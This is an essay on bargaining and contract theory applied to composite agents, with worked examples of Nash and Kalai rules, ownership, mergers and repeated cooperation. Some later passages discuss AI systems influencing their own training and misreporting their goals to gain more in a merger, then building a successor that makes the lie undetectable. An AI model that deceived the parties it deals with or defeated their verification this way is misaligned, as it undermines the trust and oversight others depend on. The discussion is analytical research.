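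Under the equal-gains rule, nobody loses when the set of possible agreements grows. Kıbrıs presents another of Kalai's theorems, which shows that this is the only rule with that property that also treats members in identical positions identically, never misses an outcome that would be better for everyone, and isn't affected by adding a constant to someone's payoffs. For a composite agent, this means that members can add resources without each having to check whether the larger pool will reduce its share. They still have to cover their contributions, and the result assumes that the acquisition doesn't change their fallbacks.

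Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981) studies a different question of timing, whether to decide before or after an uncertainty clears up. One of its conditions for a rule, as Rachmilevitch explains it, implies that an early agreement should not hurt anyone. Myerson proved that an efficient rule that meets this condition and isn't affected by losing options nobody would have chosen must either maximize a total or equalize gains.

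A rule that maximizes the total gain is hard to combine with vetoes. In the example with two opportunities, it would give the career 30 and music nothing, because each unit of gain for music means two fewer for the career. The musical part would then have no reason to contribute even one evening.

### The cost of comparing gains

To equalize the gains of the career and musical parts, someone has to decide what counts as an equal gain. The Nash rule avoids this because its result doesn't depend on the units. Under the equal-gains rule, the units matter a great deal, and a member can get more by understating its gains. If the career part doubled its numbers, the rule would give it 12 of its new units, which equal 6 of the old ones, and music would get 12. If the career part halved its numbers, it would get 15 of the old units and music would get 7.5.

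Kıbrıs shows the same effect when the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate the tariff the country will charge on EU goods. At first, both rules set the tariff halfway between the two sides' preferred rates. If the numbers representing the EU's payoffs are then doubled, the Nash rule doesn't change the tariff, but the equal-gains rule moves it to two thirds of the way from the EU's preferred rate to the country's.

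But the Nash rule has a similar weakness in its treatment of risk. If the candidate country becomes more risk-averse in a particular way, the Nash tariff falls from one half to one third, in the EU's favor. Each side therefore has a reason to pretend to be less risk-averse than it is. So a composite agent can't prevent misreporting just by choosing the Nash rule, though its members would have to misrepresent their attitude to risk rather than simply change their units.

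The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule measures each member's gain as a fraction of the most that member could get, and gives everyone the same fraction. This avoids having to judge whether a unit for music is worth as much as a unit for the career, but the division again depends on timing. The career part could get at most 30 and the music part at most 15, so a single bargain gives them 15 and 7.5. If they first settle the small opportunity at 5 each, they end up with 12.5 and 8.75, as they do under the Nash rule.

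O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, take a different approach and let the order of bargaining affect the result. Bargainers work through a list of issues, and each agreement becomes the fallback for the next. As the steps become very small, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules lead to the same path. At each point on it, member $i$ gains at the rate

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=\frac{1}{n\,\partial f/\partial u_i}$$

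where $n$ is the number of members and $f(u)$ is the time $t$ at which the combination of gains $u$ first becomes possible. If a unit for one member uses up as much as two for another, the first gains half as fast. The comparison comes from what the members can actually trade off at that moment, so nobody has to judge how much they care. The path depends only on how each member ranks the outcomes, and exaggerating the numbers makes no difference.

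Once the members fix the agenda, none of them can change the path by stopping partway and restarting from the agreement reached so far. But they could still fight over which agenda to fix. The musical part would want the small opportunity to come before the large one, and the career part would want the two combined.

Members who can pay each other avoid most of these difficulties. If Ada and Ben each value every extra sack of grain the same, the Nash rule already gives them equal gains, so it doesn't matter whether they bargain once or field by field. This works only if they have enough grain to make the payments. Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello point out in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* that Nash's rule and Kalai's predict different trades when a buyer is short of money.

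Without a currency, the members would have to choose a proportion and keep to it. The career and musical parts could agree on two to one, which gives them 15 and 7.5 whether they bargain once or twice, or on one to one, which gives them 10 each. They would probably argue over the proportion as hard as they would have argued over the gains, but they would need to do so only once. The best time to choose is before they know which opportunities will come up and whom those will favor.

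## Assigning control over gains that cannot be described in advance

Ada and Ben can agree to share grain equally because they know what it is and can measure it. But the new field may also contain something neither can describe yet, such as a mineral that becomes valuable only when someone invents a use for it. If they agreed on "half each", they would still have to argue over who may dig, how much to sell and what counts as a gain.

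Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, show how parties can agree on who will decide about something without describing it in advance. They distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide how to use a resource in any way the contract doesn't cover. In their theory, the owner of a resource is whoever holds these residual rights. If a publisher's contract with a printer covers one print run and a second would be profitable, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

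A longer contract may not help. Grossman and Hart imagine a power plant next to a coal mine, with a boiler that works badly on impure coal. Coal can contain many impurities, and the two firms can't write a rule for each. Later the problem turns out to be ash. If one firm owns the other, it can deal with the ash even though nobody thought of it beforehand. A plant that owns the mine can have the miners dig where there is less ash, and a mine that owns the plant can have the boiler modified.

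In this theory, the two sides always use the coal in the best way, because bargaining is easy once everyone can see the problem. Control matters because it sets each side's fallback in that bargain, and so its share. A manager who expects a small share of the return on an investment will invest less. If the gains from bargaining are split equally, each manager deciding how much to invest gives half the weight to what would happen without a deal, even though they always reach one.

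### How ownership changes the decision to invest

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduce residual control to the right to keep others from using an asset. In their example, the chef on a luxury yacht could spend 100 to learn a cuisine that a rich customer would value at 240. No other customer wants it, the chef can't use the skill elsewhere, and no contract made now can cover it. The yacht's skipper is easy to replace.

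If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper's permission and the customer's money. An equal three-way split gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the cost of 100, so the chef never learns the cuisine. If the customer or the chef owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the customer and gets 120, which covers the cost.

Now suppose the skipper can also spend 100 to learn the history of the local islands, which adds another 240 to the value of the trip. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper, instead of the chef, would face a three-way split. The chef and the skipper both learn only if the customer owns the yacht, even though the customer learns nothing. Control should sometimes go to an indispensable member, because the others have to bargain with that member anyway. If a resource is useless unless every member cooperates, it makes no difference who controls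 it.

Giving someone more control doesn't always lead them to put in more useful effort. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of firm scope*, point to later models in which taking assets away from someone improves their incentives, for example by discouraging them from putting effort into winning a larger share.

### Three ways to control a new resource

Suppose Ada and Ben would each give up 2 sacks to acquire a field that contains something worth 10 sacks on average, though they can't say what. Anyone who controls the whole field can collect the 10 alone. Before they find out what it is, each can also spend effort worth 4 sacks to develop skills that will add 6 to its value, but only if the person with the skills has access to the field. They split equally any gain that requires both to agree.

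| Who controls the field | Who develops skills | Ada's net gain | Ben's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Ada | +10 | −2 |
| Each controls half, and the halves work separately | Both | +5 | +5 |
| Each controls half, and the halves work only together | Neither | +3 | +3 |
| Both, each with a veto over its use | Neither | +3 | +3 |

**Control by one member** encourages that member to invest. If Ada has control, she keeps all 6 sacks that her skills add. Ben would have to bargain for access and get only 3 of the 6 sacks that his own skills would add, so he doesn't develop them. He would lose the 2 sacks he put in, so he vetoes the acquisition.

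Ada can't solve this by promising to interfere with Ben's work only when doing so would help. As Grossman and Hart point out, residual rights are by definition those nobody could specify in advance, so they can't write a contract that specifies when she may use them. But she could pay him for giving up control. If she paid him 6 sacks at the start, each would gain 4 sacks overall, more than they would with two vetoes. She would need to have the 6 sacks, and both would need a reasonable idea of what the field was worth.

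**Separate parts** give the best result in the table if each part is useful by itself. Ben no longer has to fear that Ada will shut him out, and each of them keeps the full return on any skills they develop. But they don't understand what they are dividing. The mineral might lie entirely on Ada's side, leaving Ben with nothing, or the two halves might be worthless apart.

Hart and Moore illustrate the second danger by splitting the yacht, giving the galley to the chef and the hull to the skipper. In this version other customers can also use the yacht, so the chef no longer depends on the rich customer. But the chef still needs the skipper's agreement, and so keeps only half the return on a new skill. The rich customer, who can now invest too, has to bargain with both owners and keeps a third of the return on that investment. If the chef owned the whole yacht, the chef would keep all of the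 return on their own investment, and the customer and the skipper would each keep half of theirs. The chef and the customer would then have more reason to invest than under split ownership, and the skipper would have just as much.

**Joint control with vetoes** removes the fear of exclusion. Ben can count on 5 of the 10 sacks, so he agrees to the acquisition. But if he then develops his skills, Ada can refuse to let him use them in the field until he gives her half of what they add, and he can do the same to her. Because of this hold-up problem, neither develops any skills, and they lose the 4 sacks they would have gained with separate, workable halves.

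Hart and Moore prove that, in their model, no more than one party should have a veto over any asset. If two parties have a veto, neither can use the asset without the other's consent. Giving one of them sole control strengthens that party's reason to invest without weakening the other's, since the other already needed permission.

The problem gets worse as the number of members grows. Hart and Moore divide gains by the Shapley value, which is the average amount a member adds to the group across every order in which the members could join one at a time. If A, B and C each have a veto, B's new skill produces a return only when all three have joined, and B keeps a third of it. If any two of them can decide how to use the resource, the skill produces a return as soon as B has one partner, and B keeps two-thirds. But A and C could then shut B out.

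These results assume that members invest in their own skills. When they improve the resource itself, joint control can work better, as Hart and Moore acknowledge. For example, Ada and Ben could build a barn to sell. If Ada alone would own it, Ben would have no reason to help. Joint ownership would give them both a reason to work on it, since each would get half the sale price.

The veto that persuades Ben to agree beforehand can therefore discourage both partners afterwards. The veto does little harm if the new resource is valuable as it stands, but much more if its value depends on what the members learn to do with it.

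### Filling in the details later

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, question whether parties need to rely on control. The parties in these theories can't describe the future, but they know how much it is likely to be worth to them, since otherwise they couldn't decide how much to invest. Grossman and Hart give the example of a manager who knows that each situation will make some special service valuable, but would find it too costly to list which service each one requires. Maskin and Tirole argue that parties who know their likely payoffs can write a contract about those payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

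In the simplest case, a seller will supply a good that neither side can describe yet, but both know how much the right good will be worth to the buyer. They agree that the seller will describe a good later, and the buyer will either take it for that amount or pay nothing. The seller has to offer the right good to get paid, and the two can divide the gain however they like through a payment at the start.

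If the value is also uncertain, someone has to report it truthfully. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) use an example from Hart and Moore to show how a contract can induce a truthful report. A good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer. The buyer and seller both know which, but a court doesn't, and they want the buyer to pay the true value.

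The buyer announces a value and pays it, but the seller can challenge an announcement of 10. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and gets an offer of the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller has to pay 9 to the third party as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the good. Apart from the fine, the buyer can expect to gain:

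| Buyer's response to the offer | Good is worth 14 | Good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and pay 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Refuse and wait for the coin toss | 7 | 5 |

So the buyer accepts only if the announcement was a lie. A seller who challenges a lie receives 15 instead of 10, and the buyer ends up with −1, compared with 0 for telling the truth. A seller who challenges an honest buyer loses 4. The buyer therefore tells the truth, and nobody pays a fine.

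Maskin and Tirole's general scheme is similar: one party reports which actions are possible and what each is worth to both sides, and the other can challenge the report. They prove that under certain conditions this achieves everything that a contract describing every event could. With a small change to the scheme, the parties have to describe more than one action only if there is a dispute.

One of the conditions is that the contract must not depend on facts that will no longer matter to anyone's payoff. Suppose a widget comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red if the worker didn't, and nobody cares about the color. Parties who foresee this can agree to pay only for blue widgets. If they don't foresee it, reports can't replace the missing clause, because the color doesn't affect what either party will want later. Ada and Ben could likewise miss a useful sign of who had worked hard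 because they didn't know to look for it.

### Private deals and small doubts

The fines work only if the parties would pay them. Suppose the good is worth 14, the buyer has lied, and the seller has challenged the lie. If the buyer refuses the offer, each of them faces a fine of 9 and has an even chance of getting the good, so each expects to lose 2. They would rather cancel the fines and share the 14 equally. Each would then get 7, which makes refusing better than accepting for the buyer. But the seller could get 10 without a challenge, so the seller does not challenge the lie.

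Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties could prevent such deals by registering their contract publicly and having an arbitrator carry it out, or by promising a large payment to whichever of them reveals a second contract. Maskin and Tirole also show that the parties can often tolerate renegotiation if they are even slightly risk-averse and fines can be large. The fine for a failed challenge can then be a gamble that is worth nothing to the party receiving it but hurts the party paying it. This strongly deters false challenges without giving the receiver a reason to make a valid one fail.

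Hart and Moore's *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1999) and work by the economist Ilya Segal defend the older theory with models in which the parties can't rule out renegotiation and many goods are possible, but only one will turn out to be the right one. A contract that names a good in advance will probably name the wrong one, and the parties will then bargain over the right one much as they would have without a contract. In some of these cases, the parties can do no better than to have no contract. Maskin and Tirole point out that such models assume the parties don't mind risk, which rules out the random fine. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether parties can enforce large, risky penalties.

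Aghion and colleagues raise a different problem, which remains even if nobody can renegotiate. Suppose each side has a small chance of being wrong about the good's value, and the buyer's information is much more reliable than the seller's. A buyer who believes the good is worth 14 announces 10. A seller who expects honest announcements concludes that the buyer saw evidence of a low value, and that any evidence she has of a high value is probably wrong. She expects a challenge to fail, so she doesn't make one, and the buyer saves 4. Honest reporting therefore fails in this scheme, however rare the mistakes are.

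They also prove that for a broad class of goals, tiny doubts of this kind can give any such multi-stage scheme an additional, unwanted outcome. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, considers a narrower range of doubts, on the grounds that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else. Ownership may still help when reports are unreliable. In a case where the parties have different information about a good's value, Aghion and colleagues show that an outside option, such as owning an asset, can bring investment close to the efficient level when contracts without one can't.

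A composite agent might meet some of these assumptions better than two firms would. The parts of a software system could all read the same records, so there would be less doubt about what had happened. But they would also need to know what each outcome was worth to the others, and Aghion and colleagues' result suggests that knowing this almost perfectly may not be enough.

Preventing private deals could be harder. Two firms can take their contract to an outside arbitrator, but the parts of a person that care about career and music have nobody to hold their fines and perhaps no currency for them. A designer could try to build a rule against later deals into an artificial system. The system's members would still need to assign probabilities to what a new resource would be worth to them, which may be impossible if acquiring the resource also changes the concepts they think with.

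Maskin and Tirole don't expect anyone to use their schemes in practice. They conclude that explaining why people rely on simple arrangements such as property rights probably requires a theory of limited rationality, which economics largely lacked. Assigning control is easier for members who can't think through every possible report and challenge, because they only have to remember who decides.

### Leaving out events that members can foresee

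Members could still describe every event they can think of and assign control over the rest. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) explain in *More is Less* why this can backfire. They build on the idea that people treat a contract's terms as a reference point for what they deserve, and suggest that a term written for one event can cause arguments about another.

Suppose a flood would require extra work from Ben. After a small flood, the work would take effort worth 1 sack to him and save Ada 4 sacks. After a large one, it would take effort worth 3 sacks and save her 6. They agree that Ada will pay Ben 3.5 sacks after any flood. Then a landslide, which their agreement doesn't cover, blocks the track to the farm. Clearing the track would take effort worth 6 sacks to Ben and save Ada 12.

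If the agreement had never mentioned floods, and both thought an even split was fair, they would settle on a payment of 9. But Ben remembers that he would have made 2.5 on a small flood. The landslide work creates 3 more sacks of gain than a flood would, so he adds half of that, 1.5, and expects to make 4, which requires a payment of 10. Ada thinks of a large flood, on which Ben would have made only 0.5. She adds the same 1.5, which gives him 2 and requires a payment of 8.

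They may still settle on 9, but each will feel a sack worse off than they should be. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart assume that people in this position do only what the contract strictly requires, which hurts the other side to some extent. If Ben clears the track but stops helping Ada with small jobs, the flood clause has increased the loss from the landslide.

The clause also has the benefit of preventing arguments about floods. Whether to include it depends mainly on how much the parties already disagree. If they have similar ideas about a fair split, they can bargain easily without the clause and are better off leaving it out. If each thinks it deserves nearly everything, another comparison can hardly make matters worse, so they should settle whatever they can in advance. An unlikely event is also best left out if its description covers very different cases.

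Describing an event precisely in a contract usually helps, but it can cause trouble if the event involves much larger gains than those the parties later bargain over. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart give an example in which a contract covers a job worth 50 that costs 40, and the parties later have to price one worth 10 that costs 6. If each side thinks it deserves three-quarters of any gain, and the contract doesn't mention the larger job, the seller will ask for 9 and the buyer will offer 7. If the contract sets a price of 45 for the larger job, the seller can use that price to argue for 9.5 and the buyer can use it to argue for 6.5, which widens the gap between them from 2 to 3.

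They expect contracts to become less complete as partners get to know each other and their ideas of fairness converge. Their theory may also explain why companies negotiating a takeover often let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" without listing which changes count. A general clause gives both sides a neutral reference point, while a list could make it harder to bargain over changes it left out. Members of a composite agent who already agree on what is fair could similarly specify who has control and a general rule for sharing, and leave out most particular events. Members like the language models in the hold-up games, which ignored a written price they could renegotiate, would risk less by adding clauses.

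## Making the agreement binding inside the agent

Ada and Ben can go to court if one of them breaks their agreement, but the parts of a mind have no court to enforce theirs. If the career part stops paying for music lessons once the lawyer's salary arrives, the musical part can't appeal to anyone. The parts of a software system have the same problem unless somebody builds them something like a court.

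Something inside the agent has to do each of the jobs a court does. A court keeps a record of what the parties agreed. If the only record is in the career part's memory, the career part can revise the terms as it likes. A court also checks whether the parties complied, so the musical part needs some way to see where the salary goes.

A court doesn't let one party change the rules, but a member that can rewrite the agent's decision process can change the rules in its own favor and then obey them. This may be hard to prevent in a system that keeps learning. In the essay *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that AI systems may come to influence their own training, for example by choosing the data they learn from or which actions they try out. A member with such influence could change how the agent decides without changing any written rule.

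Finally, a court applies old terms to new circumstances. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to get to heaven, but who later realizes that heaven and souls don't exist. The believer could drop the goal, replace it with something similar, such as avoiding torture while alive, or keep asking what would be best if heaven did exist. A promise about souls would raise the same problem, so members should agree on who will reinterpret a term when its concepts no longer fit. The terms also have to keep working when members' abilities change, because if A becomes much cleverer than B, B may no longer be able to tell whether A's accounts are honest.

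### Reneging and renegotiation

A binding agreement doesn't have to be permanent. Suppose Ada and Ben have agreed to take 5 sacks each, but Ben breaks his leg and Ada brings in the harvest alone. They can renegotiate and agree that she should now get 6, but if she takes 6 without asking, she has reneged, even if 6 is fair.

The difference can depend on who holds the grain while they talk. If Ada loads all 10 sacks onto her cart and then offers Ben 3, he may say yes because 3 is better than nothing. His consent means little, because she had already broken the agreement by the time she made the offer. Ben has to be able to refuse and still get his 5 sacks. The old terms should stay in force until everyone bound by them accepts new ones, and the partners should store the harvest where neither can take it alone.

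Even freely given consent can cause problems, as it did in the hold-up games, so members may have to rule out in advance some changes that they would all accept later. They would then be stuck with the old terms if something unexpected made those terms bad for everyone.

One member of an agent might also be able to change another member's goals until the other consents to breaking their agreement. If the career part could train the musical part to stop caring about music, the musical part would willingly release it from every promise. It would make sense to treat such training as reneging unless the musical part had agreed to it beforehand.

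### Merging into one set of goals

Members could avoid needing a court by merging into a single party. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares cooperation between two AI systems with cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners have to keep making sure that managers serve the owners' interests.

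Dai suggests that AI systems could avoid that cost too, by building a new system to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions and then giving it all their information and property. They would need to check its goals only once, while building it.

The weights can cause problems, as an example of Ngo's shows. Alice and Bob care only about how much cake they each get, and the tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. Suppose they merge into an agent that has 10 cakes to give out:

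| Weight on Alice's cakes | Weight on Bob's cakes | What the merged agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Gives Alice all 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Gives Bob all 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Has no preference between any two divisions |

With weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, each cake adds more to the weighted total if Alice gets it, so Bob never gets any. With equal weights, even a tiny incentive could lead the agent to give everything to either of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose weight is higher, but the loser would have a strong incentive to renege.

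One reader replied that people who really valued cake this way should be happy to merge. Suppose each could get 5 cakes alone, but a merged agent could make 11 by baking only for whoever turns out to be easier to supply. If each is equally likely to be that person, each can expect 5.5 cakes on average. The problem also disappears if each extra cake matters less to them than the last. With logarithmic values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would split 10 cakes into 6 for Alice and 4 for Bob.

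Ngo answered that such a deal is fragile. Alice and Bob would each have a reason to lie about the cost of supplying them, and whoever learned they would get no cake would have a reason to back out. Outsiders could also interfere. For example, a friend of Alice's might sell the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and the agent might then spend Bob's resources on feeding her. The reader is right that both should want to sign, since 5.5 is more than 5. But one of them will end up with 11 cakes and the other with none, so the deal will last only if the one with none can't undo it.

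Dai found another case in which a weighted average fails. One AI system wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60 percent turned into staples, and neither values anything less. An even split is useless to both, and so is a destructive war. A merged system with equal weights would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. If both systems knew beforehand which goal that was, the system with the other goal would refuse to merge.

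A reader suggested that both systems first hand over their power, then let a coin they both trust choose the goal, and only then build the new system. The loser would have nothing left to fight with. Alice and Bob could likewise hand over their power before tossing their coin. But both sides would have to trust whatever held their power during the toss.

### Building a successor together

Tim Freeman proposed a way for AI systems to create that kind of trust. To prove to system B what program it runs, system A agrees to let a new machine replace it. Both systems watch the construction to check that the new machine runs the right program, and A then hands over everything it owns to the machine and shuts down. Dai extended the idea to mergers, in which A and B agree on one program, build a machine together to run it, and both hand over their resources.

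A might worry that B will keep its resources after A has handed over its own. They can guard against this in how they program the machine. If only one system has handed over its resources, the machine acts just as that system would have acted alone. It carries out their agreement only once it has both sets of resources, so neither system loses by going first.

Readers who worked out a mathematical version of joint construction for two players found that it could enforce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee alone. In principle, joint construction can therefore replace a court. The players would still have to bargain over the division, because the machine could enforce a very uneven one as reliably as an equal one.

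Ngo's main objection is that the method works only if the goals are explicit in the program. A neural network's goals may be impossible to read from the numbers that make it up. B could watch A copy all those numbers into the new machine and still not know whether the machine would share anything.

A member could also misreport its goals and then make the lie true. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 cakes by the Nash rule, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. Each should get 5. But A says that going without cake makes it so angry that its first 4 cakes only bring it back to where it would be without a deal. If A's share is $x$, the rule now maximizes

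$$(x-4)(10-x)$$

and gives A 7 cakes. A can then have the new machine built to get angry in exactly that way. B's inspection finds nothing wrong, and A has gained 2 cakes by the standards of its original goals.

One reply was that members should look for each other's real goals in historical records, such as evidence of how each system learned its goals. Ngo doubted that this would work between equally capable systems, because one side can put as much effort into deception as the other puts into detecting it. Another reader thought that AI systems might learn to show each other their inner workings in a way they couldn't fake, provided that both did so. Members that have shared records from the start should find it easier to verify each other's goals, since A would have had to start faking its anger before there was any cake to divide.

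People can't rebuild themselves like this, but other kinds of minds might be able to change their goals without merging. Dai suggests that a group of them could adopt the same combined goals if a trusted third party checked that every member had changed. If groups kept combining until only two were left, no third party would remain to check them. A composite agent with two members has that problem from the start, unless a designer or some other outsider can check.

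### Keeping some power

One reader defended full mergers by arguing that members should never settle for an arrangement if another would be better for all of them. The arrangements that meet this standard all maximize some weighted sum of the members' utilities, sometimes with a coin toss to choose the weights.

Ngo replied with the example of a married couple. If each spouse makes some decisions alone, their choices will sometimes conflict, and they could do better if one of them decided everything while caring equally about both. But neither spouse would trust the other with that much power, because whoever had it could ignore the other's wishes. They will probably both keep some power and accept some waste.

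Suppose that on the farm, Ada decides what to plant and Ben decides when to water it. They don't always coordinate, so they harvest 10 sacks a year and take 5 each, while a single manager could harvest 12. Ada offers to manage everything and give Ben 6 sacks. If she broke that promise, he would get only 1 and could do nothing about it. Ben should accept only if he thinks she is at least 80 percent likely to keep her word. If he is less sure, he should refuse, and they will harvest 2 fewer sacks a year than they could.

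Some ways of sharing power need very little trust. If one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter can get half by cutting evenly, and the chooser can get at least half by taking the bigger piece. Members could also each take charge of one type of decision, draw lots for who makes each decision, or vote. Ngo points out that such procedures, like rights of control, can handle problems that nobody foresaw while bargaining. They work less well when one member knows more than another. When Ada splits the new field in two and Ben picks a half, he can still lose out if she knows which half contains the clay and he doesn't.

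Shared power can also make an agent harder to run. *Coalitional agency* mentions Robin Hanson's writing on organizations that decay as the boundaries between their parts break down, and Ngo admits that letting many members weigh in on every decision encourages this. Giving each member a clearly separate area of responsibility might help. The agent could also reorganize itself periodically, but members may not trust a top-down reorganization to serve their interests.

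### Keeping promises as a policy

Members could also make a policy of keeping their promises, even when breaking one would benefit them. Scott Garrabrant, who developed geometric rationality, gives the example of a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options.

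But Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much better than either city. For Alice, California is about as good as Boston. They decide to move to California if Bob gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan as a whole already favours him so much.

Garrabrant doesn't give figures, but these gains would fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
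|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob's gain | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If California isn't possible, the product of their gains is 3 in Atlanta and 8 in Boston, so they choose Boston. With an 80 percent chance of California and Boston as the backup, Alice can expect 2 and Bob 8.8, for a product of 17.6. With Atlanta as the backup, they can expect 2.2 and 8.2, for a product of 18.04, so they choose Atlanta.

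Then the offer doesn't come. Bob has lost California and is supposed to move to the city he likes least, even though the same rule would choose Boston if they started again. If he insisted on Boston, he would be breaking the agreement.

The possibility that he will do this could stop them from trying for California at all. Suppose Bob's application would lower Alice's payoff by 0.1, because she would have to put off other plans. If she trusts him, she can expect 2.1, more than the 2 she would get by moving straight to Boston. If she is sure he will break his promise, she can expect only 1.9, so she vetoes the application. She should agree only if she thinks he is at least 50 percent likely to keep his word.

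Bob might be able to renegotiate instead. If the gains were sums of money, he could offer Alice 2 to move to Boston, and both would be better off than in Atlanta. One reader argued that the couple should have agreed on such compensation from the start. Garrabrant replied that he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for one spouse to compensate the other efficiently.

The plan violates the independence axiom, a standard rule of rational choice. Under this rule, the couple's preference between Atlanta and Boston shouldn't depend on what they would have done if the offer had come. Another reader objected that an ordinary utility function could produce the same choice if it accounted for whether Bob got the offer. Moving to Atlanta after losing the chance of California would then be a different outcome from moving there when California was never possible.

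The essay *On The Independence Axiom* replies that this kind of objection could excuse any choice, so the axiom would forbid nothing. But the dispute makes little difference to Alice. Either way, the couple's choice depends on a chance that has already passed, so they need a reliable record of what that chance was and what Bob promised.

The essay also argues that agents who keep to such plans aren't easy to exploit. It relies on a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that agents must obey the independence axiom if they always carry out their plans and, at each step, consider only what is still possible. A couple who looked only at what was still possible might pay a little to make Atlanta their backup, then pay again to switch to Boston when the offer failed to arrive. If they refuse to reconsider the plan, nobody can charge them twice. The philosopher Edward McClennen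 called this resolute choice.

In a comment on the essay, Elliott Thornley raised a difficulty that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson had identified. If Bob still prefers Boston when it is time to move, going to Atlanta means acting against his own preferences. If he has changed his preferences to fit the plan, his new preferences don't defend the ones he started with. The essay's author replied that an agent can have a preference about the whole course of events, and that this preference stays the same when the news arrives. That could work for a couple who think as one person, but Bob has preferences separate from Alice's and can buy his own ticket to Boston.

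Promises may be even harder to rely on if the members change a great deal. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo imagines an agent that has become far more capable since it made a promise. The earlier version may have been badly mistaken, so keeping the promise can require a large sacrifice. The earlier version probably also could not predict whether its successor would keep the promise, and some of the main arguments for keeping promises without enforcement depend on such predictions.

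Ngo suggests that agents could learn to trust themselves over time. An agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes today, so it loses a valuable way of planning. Keeping old promises may also take only a small share of an agent's resources once it has far more of them. Ngo describes these ideas as speculative. They seem less convincing when one member makes a promise to another, because a member that has become strong enough may no longer need anyone's trust.

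### When future cooperation is enough

Members who will keep dealing with each other can threaten to stop cooperating. Suppose A, B and C receive 90 units in each period and have agreed to take 30 each. A could seize all 90 once, but the others would then stop cooperating, and A would get only 10 in every later period. If $\delta$ is A's discount factor, the weight it puts on each period relative to the one before, A keeps the bargain when

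$$\frac{30}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 90+\frac{10\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the value of getting 30 in every period, starting now, and the right side is the value of getting 90 now and 10 in every later period. Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $30\ge 90-80\delta$, so A keeps the bargain if its discount factor is at least 0.75. If A seizes everything, it gains 60 once and then loses 20 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.75, the present value of those losses is 60, equal to the gain.

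The result depends on how quickly and how strongly the others can respond:

| What happens if A seizes everything | Discount factor A needs to keep the bargain |
|---|---|
| A gets 90 once, then nothing | At least 0.67 |
| A gets 90 once, then 10 per period | At least 0.75 |
| A gets 90 twice before the others notice, then 10 per period | At least 0.87 |
| A gets 90 once, then 25 per period | At least 0.92 |
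| A gets 90 in every period | None is high enough |

If A can take 90 in every period, it loses nothing later by taking 90 now, so caring more about the future doesn't make it more willing to settle for 30.

Even a fairly small chance of that outcome can be enough to ruin the agreement. Suppose that seizing everything has a probability $q$ of permanently ending the others' power to respond, and that A otherwise gets 10 in each later period. A then keeps the bargain only if

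$$\delta(1-q)\ \ge\ 0.75$$

With a 10 percent chance of ending the others' power, A needs a discount factor of at least 0.83. With a 25 percent chance, it would need a discount factor of 1, which means giving the distant future as much weight as the present.

These calculations assume that B and C will carry out their threat. If a breakdown in cooperation would also hurt them, A may expect them to forgive it and negotiate a new deal. Their threat is more believable if they can manage without A or replace it.

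Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studies this problem where no outside court exists. A leader needs captains to win battles against rivals and has to promise them an income after victory. But once the leader has won, he is tempted to stop paying. In Myerson's example, the leader collects 90 per period, has a discount rate of 5 percent, and faces a new challenger every five periods on average.

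If rivals each have 30 captains, a leader does best before a battle with 30 too. Each captain needs an income of 2.5 to make fighting worthwhile, which leaves the ruler with 15. With no challenger in sight, paying the captains as promised is worth 100 to the ruler, while keeping all the revenue until the next challenger arrives and then losing without a fight is worth 360.

The captains' response to cheating determines whether they can believe the leader's promises:

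| How the captains are organized | What happens if the leader cheats one of them | Largest rival force against which the leader can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| They deal with the leader separately | Only the cheated captain withdraws support | About 12 captains |
| They share information in a "weak court" | All refuse to fight for the leader in future | About 16 captains |
| They can also bring the leader down, in a "strong court" | The leader loses power immediately | About 38 captains |

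If the court is weak, the leader can cheat and enjoy 360 before being punished, so nobody will join that leader against a rival with 30 captains. A strong court makes cheating worthless, which lets the leader make believable promises and recruit the full 30. Leaders therefore benefit from giving their supporters the power to remove them.

For this to work, the captains need to know how the leader is treating the others. Regular gatherings can be enough, since everyone may infer from an unexpected absence that something is wrong. Likewise, B and C should be able to compare what they have received without going through A, and to act together before A can benefit from what it has taken.

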